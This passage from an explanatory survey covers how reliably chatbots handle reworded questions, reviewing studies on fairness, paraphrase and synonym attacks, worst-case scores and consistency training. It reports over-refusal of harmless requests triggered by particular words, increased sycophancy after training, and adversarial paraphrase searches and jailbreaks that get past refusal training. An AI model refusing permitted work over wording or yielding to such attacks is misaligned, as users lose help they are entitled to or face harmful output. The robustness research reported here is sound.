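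**A weighted index** gives one number and an easy ranking, but the ranking depends on the weights. Suppose the index is 100 minus a weighted average of the loss and the gap. With equal weights, chatbot 4 scores 94, chatbot 2 scores 92.5 and chatbot 1 scores 90. With three quarters of the weight on the gap, chatbot 2 scores 96.25, chatbot 1 scores 92.5 and chatbot 4 comes last with 92. Chatbot 3 scores 100 with any weights, although it is wrong almost a quarter of the time.

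With two groups and two styles, it is best to publish all four cells and the number of questions in each, because readers can calculate any of these scores from them. A full table of 72 cells can go in an appendix, next to a summary that includes the average and the worst quarter.

### Whether robustness training also improves fairness

If some groups write more often in styles that a chatbot handles poorly, making it more robust to style should probably narrow some of the gaps between groups. This reasoning doesn't apply to a chatbot that treats groups differently in every style.

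In *Does Robustness Improve Fairness?* (2021), Pruksachatkun, Krishna and colleagues at Amazon ran the first direct test for language. They used two training methods that protect a classifier against synonym swaps. One calculates an upper limit on the error that any combination of listed synonyms could cause, and trains the model to lower that limit. The other swaps synonyms at random during training. The synonym lists did not include direct gender swaps such as "boy" for "girl".

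The researchers measured unfairness by adding up how far each group's error rates lay from the overall rates. On toxic comments, this score fell from 0.508 to 0.184 for a small neural network and from 0.553 to 0.286 for BERT. For the task of guessing people's occupations from their biographies, they compared only the rates of correct identification. That score fell only slightly, from 0.131 to 0.127 for the small network and from 0.148 to 0.134 for BERT.

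Performance often suffered, with accuracy on the biographies falling by 4 to 5 points. Pruksachatkun and colleagues also warn that a useless model can get a perfect score on their fairness measure, since a classifier that never detects anything has the same detection rate for every group.

Adding gender swaps to the synonym lists reduced unfairness on the biographies, to 0.104 and 0.097, but increased it on the comments compared with using synonyms alone. The researchers suggest that their list of male and female words did not help the other groups in the comments, such as gay and non-binary people.

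Some of the paper's claims are stronger than its results support. It says synonym training beat ordinary methods of reducing bias on both datasets, but for the small network, all three ordinary methods did better on the biographies. It also recommends combining synonym training with these methods. On the comments, only one combination improved on synonym training alone, lowering unfairness slightly to 0.165. The other two left it much higher, at 0.459 and 0.473. The paper cites earlier work outside language that found a trade-off between fairness and resistance to attack.

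In a later study, Li and colleagues retrained their four classifiers on failures that their own search had found. Cases in which only the original text stayed right fell from 25.9 to 13.5 percent, and cases in which both texts failed fell from 42.9 to 30.6 percent. But the training examples included unfair outcomes as well as fragile ones, so the experiment does not show that robustness training alone makes a model fairer. The test cases also came from the same kind of search, and a different search might have found more failures.

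For chatbots, the closest evidence comes from methods that don't change the model. Zhong and colleagues had a model rephrase each message several times, answer every version and keep the most common answer. On predictions of people's income, the largest difference between groups fell from 0.16 to about 0.09. They used a model with 7 billion parameters. Another language model invented the groups' writing styles, so the result may reflect stereotypes of how people write.

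Xu and colleagues searched 55 system prompts, the standing instructions a developer gives a chatbot, for the mixture that most improved the worst cell while keeping the average within half a percent of the best available during selection. This improved the worst quarter of cells for all five models in both subjects, compared with choosing on the average alone. The gains were small, between 0.001 and 0.071 points on scores of about 1.4 to 2.8, and the average hardly changed.

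## Where the test overlaps with adversarial robustness

A wording test becomes an adversarial test when someone searches for wording that makes the chatbot fail. "Fridge" in place of "refrigerator" may come from a hurried user, a tester's list, or a program that has already tried 500 other changes. The chatbot receives the same words in each case, but testers can draw different conclusions from the result depending on how the words were chosen.

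### The average, the worst of a list and the worst of all

For a base message *x*, let *a(x′)* be 1 if the chatbot answers the rewording *x′* correctly and 0 if it does not.

| Who picks the wording | Quantity | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Users; the tester samples what they write | Average of *a(x′)* over users' wordings | Users get a right answer this often |
| The tester, who fixes a list *L* in advance | min *a(x′)* over *x′* in *L* | The chatbot is right in every wording on the list |
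| An opponent, who may use anything in the allowed set *Φ* | min *a(x′)* over *x′* in *Φ* | No allowed wording makes the chatbot fail |

Averaged over many questions, the minimum over a list is the worst-case score.

Suppose people word the rice question in 1,000 equally common ways, and the chatbot gets ten of them wrong. Users then get the right answer 99 percent of the time. A test of ten randomly chosen wordings will include none of the bad ones about nine times in ten, so the chatbot will probably pass. But an opponent with enough tries will find a bad wording, and the chatbot's minimum score over the allowed set is 0.

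The right measure depends on whether anyone benefits from a failure. Nobody gains from wrong advice about rice, so the average across wordings is a sensible measure. But if a shop's chatbot can grant refunds, a customer who finds a wording that produces an undeserved refund can use it again and post it online, so even one bad wording in a thousand may be too many.

A search can prove that a chatbot is vulnerable, but it can rarely prove the opposite. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, estimate how many candidates a thorough search needs. They treat the rewordings near a message as points in a space with *q* dimensions, one for each independent way the wording can vary. For random candidates to come within a small distance *δ* of every point, their number has to grow roughly as

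*δ^(−q) × log(1/δ)*.

If *δ* is 0.1, the first factor is 100 for two dimensions and 10 billion for ten. An opponent who knows which direction changes the model's output fastest can search only along that direction, where about ten candidates are enough. This search can therefore succeed even when thousands of random paraphrases find nothing.

The space is only an approximation, since nobody can write a sentence halfway between one that uses "keep" and one that uses "last", and the theory covers classifiers, not chatbots. But the practical advice applies to both. When a search finds no failures, the report should include the number of tries and the method for choosing them, because the result means little without them.

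### Shared tools, different rules

Kumar and Mishra list resistance to attack and sensitivity to prompt wording as separate but overlapping dimensions of robustness. The overlap is mostly in the tools. Both tests require writing prompt variants and checking their meaning, and a language model can do both tasks.

An adversarial test needs a threat model, a description of what the opponent knows and may do. In a white-box attack the opponent can inspect the model's parameters, while in a black-box attack they can only send messages and read the replies. The tester must also set a search budget, such as 100 tries per question, and decide what failure rate is acceptable. A test of ordinary wording has no opponent, so its sample should resemble what users write, and a failure rate of 2 percent may be tolerable if the failures are harmless.

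Errors in the meaning check also matter more when variants are found by searching. Suppose 3 of every 100 variants that pass the check have changed the meaning. In a random sample, they can distort the flip rate by at most 3 percentage points. But a search that keeps the most harmful variant of each question may well select one of them, because changing a question's meaning is an easy way to change the answer.

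*SPARTA* (2025) gives an example from models that take a text description and outline the matching object in a picture. A search produced a paraphrase so vague that it could have meant a sauce, an oil or a dressing, yet language models rated such paraphrases as valid. People should therefore review the failures that a search finds, and there are usually few enough to review them all.

### The worst of eleven wordings

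Cao, Cai and colleagues argued in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) that testers should report the worst result as well as the average. They had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each request in a small, varied collection, then corrected them by hand. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, and six open models answered the original request and all ten paraphrases. GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with one of its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's answer was better, so a score of 50 meant equal quality.

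Llama 2 70B had the highest score on the original wordings, 32.2. Its average over all eleven wordings was 29.2, but it scored only 9.4 when the researchers took the worst wording of each request and 54.9 when they took the best. The researchers also calculated what these scores would have been with fewer wordings:

| Wordings per request | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst | 29.2 | 21.0 | 17.5 | 14.0 | 11.2 | 9.4 |
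| Best | 29.2 | 37.3 | 42.0 | 47.6 | 52.2 | 54.9 |

Cao and colleagues considered ten paraphrases enough because the curve flattens, but the eleventh wording still lowered the worst score by about half a point, and a twelfth would probably have lowered it again. They describe the worst score as a lower bound on performance, but it is an upper bound on the true minimum because an untested wording could score lower. As in Brittlebench, randomness also makes the worst score look worse than it is.

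The worst wording was rarely the same for different models. The three Llama models shared a worst wording on 2 percent of requests and the two Gemma models on 13 percent. Cao and colleagues interpret this as greater agreement within a family, but chance alone would produce about 1 percent for three models and 9 percent for two. A published list of bad wordings would therefore help little in testing another model. Models also struggled to recognize bad wordings. When asked to choose between the best and worst wording of a request, Llama 2 70B picked the better one 59 percent of the time, and the other models did little better than guessing.

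These models are long out of date, and newer ones lose less when a question changes its wording. But a stronger search still finds many failures. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small language model to write paraphrases that cause wrong answers. During training, a paraphrase earned no reward if a judge model decided that its meaning had changed. The table shows how often models then failed questions that they had answered correctly in the original wording:

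| Questions | GPT-5, one paraphrase | GPT-5, worst of five | Llama 3.1 8B, one paraphrase | Llama 3.1 8B, worst of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 9.9% | 26.0% | 34.8% | 71.1% |
| PopQA | 8.3% | 17.6% | 36.5% | 80.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 6.2% | 14.6% | 55.1% | 87.0% |

If GPT-5's failures on SimpleQuestions had been independent, it would have failed on at least one of five paraphrases for 41 percent of the questions. The actual figure was 26 percent, so the failures cluster on certain questions. Starting only from questions the model got right also inflates these figures, as in Pan and colleagues' dialect test.

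Training made the generator better at finding failures, but much of the gain came from better paraphrasing. Llama 3.1 8B failed 34 percent of TruthfulQA questions when given one paraphrase from the untrained generator, and 55 percent when given one from the trained generator. But only 65 percent of the untrained generator's paraphrases kept the meaning, compared with 87 percent of the trained generator's, and paraphrases that changed the meaning could not count as failures. Dividing the failure rates by these shares gives a rough failure rate per valid paraphrase of 53 percent before training and 63 percent after. Reports of a search program's success rate should therefore include the share of its variants that are valid.

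### Synonym attacks and guarantees

Earlier research on attacks focused on text classifiers. A typical attack replaces words with synonyms, keeps the changes that lower the classifier's confidence in the right label, and continues until the label changes or it runs out of tries.

In *Double Perturbation*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021) ran two such programs on film reviews. One review compared a film to "a bad high school production of grease", meaning the musical. The first program replaced "bad" with "naughty" and "grease" with "lubrication". The second replaced "bad" with "great", and the classifier then rated the review as positive. The program counted this as a successful attack, although the classifier had arguably responded correctly to the new word.

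A search cannot try everything. If each of ten words can stay as it is or change to one of three synonyms, there are 4¹⁰, or about a million, versions of the sentence. A guarantee covers all of them without testing each one. Suppose a simple classifier adds up a score for each word and calls a review positive if the total is above zero:

| Word in the review | Score | Lowest score among the word and its listed synonyms |
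|---|---|---|
| deep | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| meaningful | +0.9 | +0.4 |
| film | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| Total | +1.5 | +0.3 |

Even the worst combination scores +0.3, so no choice of listed synonyms can make this review negative. Interval bound propagation does something similar for neural networks. It calculates the lowest and highest value that each part of the network could take under any combination of synonyms, and passes these limits from layer to layer. One of the training methods that Pruksachatkun and colleagues tested for fairness uses these limits.

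Of these results, only such a guarantee supports the claim about all allowed wordings, and it covers only wordings made by swapping in words from the synonym list. Training of this kind reduced the first program's success against a convolutional network, a type of neural network, from 62 to 23 percent. The second program could use words outside the list, and its success fell only from 71 to 64 percent. Zhang and colleagues left BERT out of this comparison because they knew of no effective way to train it like this. Chatbots are much larger than BERT and write free text instead of choosing a label, so a similar guarantee would be even harder to obtain for them.

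### Robust sentences with fragile neighbours

A guarantee also covers only the sentences that someone has checked. "Double Perturbation" tests the classifier on nearby sentences in two steps. A program first changes a few words of a test sentence to produce a natural-sounding neighbour, which may have a different meaning. It then swaps one word of the neighbour for a listed synonym and checks whether the classifier's label changes.

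In the *Grease* review, the program changed "grease" to "musicals". In the resulting sentence, replacing "bad" with "unhealthy" changed the label. The first change does not have to preserve the meaning, because the test compares only the two versions of the resulting sentence, one with "bad" and one with "unhealthy".

| Classifier | Attack success on test sentences, ordinary training | Attack success on test sentences, robust training | Sentences with a fragile neighbour, robust training |
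|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 57% | 28% | 88.4% |
| Convolutional network | 62% | 23% | 96.0% |
| LSTM | 60% | 24% | 77.5% |
| Transformer | 73% | 56% | 96.2% |

The attack in the first two columns used only listed synonyms. It still succeeded on some sentences after robust training because the guarantee does not cover every sentence. But even the convolutional network, which resisted this attack on 77 percent of the test sentences, had a fragile neighbour for 96 percent of them. The program could change up to six words to reach a neighbour and changed 1.3 words on average.

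Some of these were not real failures. When people rated the sentiment of 100 neighbours before and after the synonym swap, their rating stayed the same for only 71. If that share holds across the 96 percent, about 68 percent of test sentences have a genuine fragile neighbour. The true figure is probably higher, since a longer search might have found valid examples to replace faulty ones.

The 96 percent also comes from a search in which a single fragile neighbour is enough to count, so it is not the share of similar sentences on which the classifiers failed. A search can have many neighbours to try. In another experiment, changing up to three words produced about 68,000 per sentence on average. That experiment measured gender bias, using the average over the neighbours instead of the worst case. Swapping "actor" for "actress" in the only two suitable test sentences made the classifier slightly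 more negative. Averaged over 141,780 neighbours, the same swap made it more positive, so the two sentences had given the wrong direction.

A fixed list of variants tests a chatbot only on the questions in that list. A chatbot may give the same answer to all five wordings of the rice question and still give different answers when a user asks about cooked barley in the "refrigerator" and in the "fridge". Developers who train a chatbot on a published list can raise its score without improving much else. Testers should therefore keep some questions and some wordings private and regularly replace both, because new questions matter as much as new wordings.

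### Refusals that depend on a word

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) note in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that simple changes to a prompt can compromise a model's training to refuse inappropriate requests, so refusals depend partly on style. An ordinary wording test should cover the opposite error, in which a chatbot refuses a harmless request because of its wording. A user who asks how to "kill" a frozen program should get the same help as one who asks how to "stop" it.

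In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) took harmless requests that a model tended to refuse and replaced the word that contributed most to the refusal with a synonym. Across eight open models, this lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing an unimportant word, which serves as a paraphrase baseline, changed the rate by at most 2 points, so the effect came from particular words and not from editing in general. The researchers searched for the most influential words, so replacing an average word with a synonym would have a smaller effect.

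Adding an alarming word to a harmless request also increased refusals, but this is weaker evidence of poor robustness. In 98.6 percent of the refusals, the model treated the added word as part of the request. The word arguably changed the meaning of the message, so a different response may have been reasonable.

*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) tests whether the content of an added sentence or its wording affects how often models refuse. Small models that organisations can run on their own computers refused more requests when an opening sentence said the request came from a lawyer or a supreme court. The researchers then paraphrased that sentence and repeated the test on the requests that the models refused most. One model, Llama, refused 11 or 12 of 200 requests with either version of the lawyer sentence. Another, Apertus, refused 34 with the original and 57 with the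 paraphrase. The paper attributes the effect to the claim of authority rather than its wording. The claim does matter, since refusals stayed well above the level without any such sentence, but for Apertus the wording matters too.

The older public test sets may no longer reveal such problems in commercial chatbots. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) found them close to saturated for six production models in August 2026. Testers can instead look for refusals in their own variants, and should count a change from help to refusal separately from a change in the advice.

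### Training a model to give the same answer

Training a model to treat variants of a message alike can make it more robust to both ordinary rewording and adversarial attacks. But the gains do not always carry over to new cases, and the model may learn to ignore information it needs.

Irpan and colleagues used consistency training, which teaches a model to respond to an altered message as it responds to the original. In the main version, the model's own answer to the original message becomes the training target for the altered one, so nobody has to supply correct answers. On one set of harmful requests, the success rate of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 67.8 percent to 2.9 percent after the training.

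After the training, the model also refused more harmless requests. It answered 75.5 percent of harmless requests that looked harmful. With a milder method, which matches the model's internal activations instead of its answers, it answered 88.3 percent, but 38.1 percent of attacks succeeded, compared with 5.7 percent for the main method on the same tests. There were only 191 harmless requests, so the gap between the two answer rates is uncertain. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding suitable harmless examples to the training would solve the problem, but they did not test this.

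Training on difficult paraphrases can also help with ordinary ones. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on paraphrases from their generator and tested it on up to eight paraphrases of each question, including some by other language models. These are the results on SimpleQuestions with paraphrases by DeepSeek-V3, which nobody had trained to cause errors:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
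|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 21.6% | 26.3% |
| Right on every paraphrase | 5.7% | 18.3% |
| Right on at least one paraphrase | 42.0% | 36.0% |

The model became much more consistent, but the number of questions it never got right increased. If the best-case score estimates what a model knows, the training made some of that knowledge harder to reach. The baseline is the model before any extra training, so practice on factual questions may explain part of the improvement. In an older attempt, Cao and colleagues trained Llama 2 70B to make its predictions agree across paraphrases, but its average score fell from 29.2 to 26.4 and its worst score from 9.4 to 8.0.

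Combining the model's predictions for all eleven wordings into one answer worked better. This raised the worst score to 31.4, slightly above the old average. But every wording then gets the same answer, so the best score also fell to 31.4. Each answer also takes several times as much computation.

In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) examined what models learn from four kinds of consistency training. They trained two small models to ignore hints such as "I believe the answer is B", which came before the question and were wrong about four fifths of the time.

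All four methods made the models less likely to follow wrong hints, but they reduced the influence of correct hints by about as much. The improvement also depended on the hint's position. In one test, when the hint came first, every method removed at least 80 percent of the errors caused by wrong hints. When the hint came after the answer options, two of the methods removed only 14 to 28 percent. The models had mostly learned to discount hints in the position where they had seen them during training, which is the same weakness that robustness to a fixed list has.

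The loss of correct hints is less serious than it may seem, because a model that can't answer a question has little basis for telling a correct hint from a wrong one, and the untrained models often followed both. Still, a chatbot should sometimes take a user's word. If someone writes "I think I might be allergic to penicillin", the answer should change. Kumar and Mishra also warn that enforcing consistency rigidly could make a model less adaptable to new inputs.

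Consistency training can also spread a model's faults, because it copies the model's original answer, good or bad. *Position* (2026), which argues for making consistency a training goal, cites experiments in which the training made models more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to agree with the user. According to Gupta and colleagues, those models were already sycophantic beforehand. In their work on refusals, Irpan and colleagues reduced this risk by using only requests that the model had originally responded to safely.

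Testers can check whether a model has learned to ignore its instructions by giving it messages that should get different answers. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) did this with OpenVLA, a model that controls a robot. The researchers trained it on 210 phrasings of ten instructions, and trained a second copy for just as long on the original phrasings to separate the effect of varied wording from that of extra training. They then gave the robot the wrong instruction for a scene. A model that ignored instructions would have carried on with the usual task, but this one completed that task less than 3 percent of the time. Adding an explicit reward for consistency to the training on varied phrasings had no measurable benefit.

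A tester can easily run the same check on a chatbot after consistency training by asking how long cooked rice keeps in the refrigerator and how long it keeps unrefrigerated. If both questions now get "four days", the training has made the chatbot ignore a difference that should change the answer.
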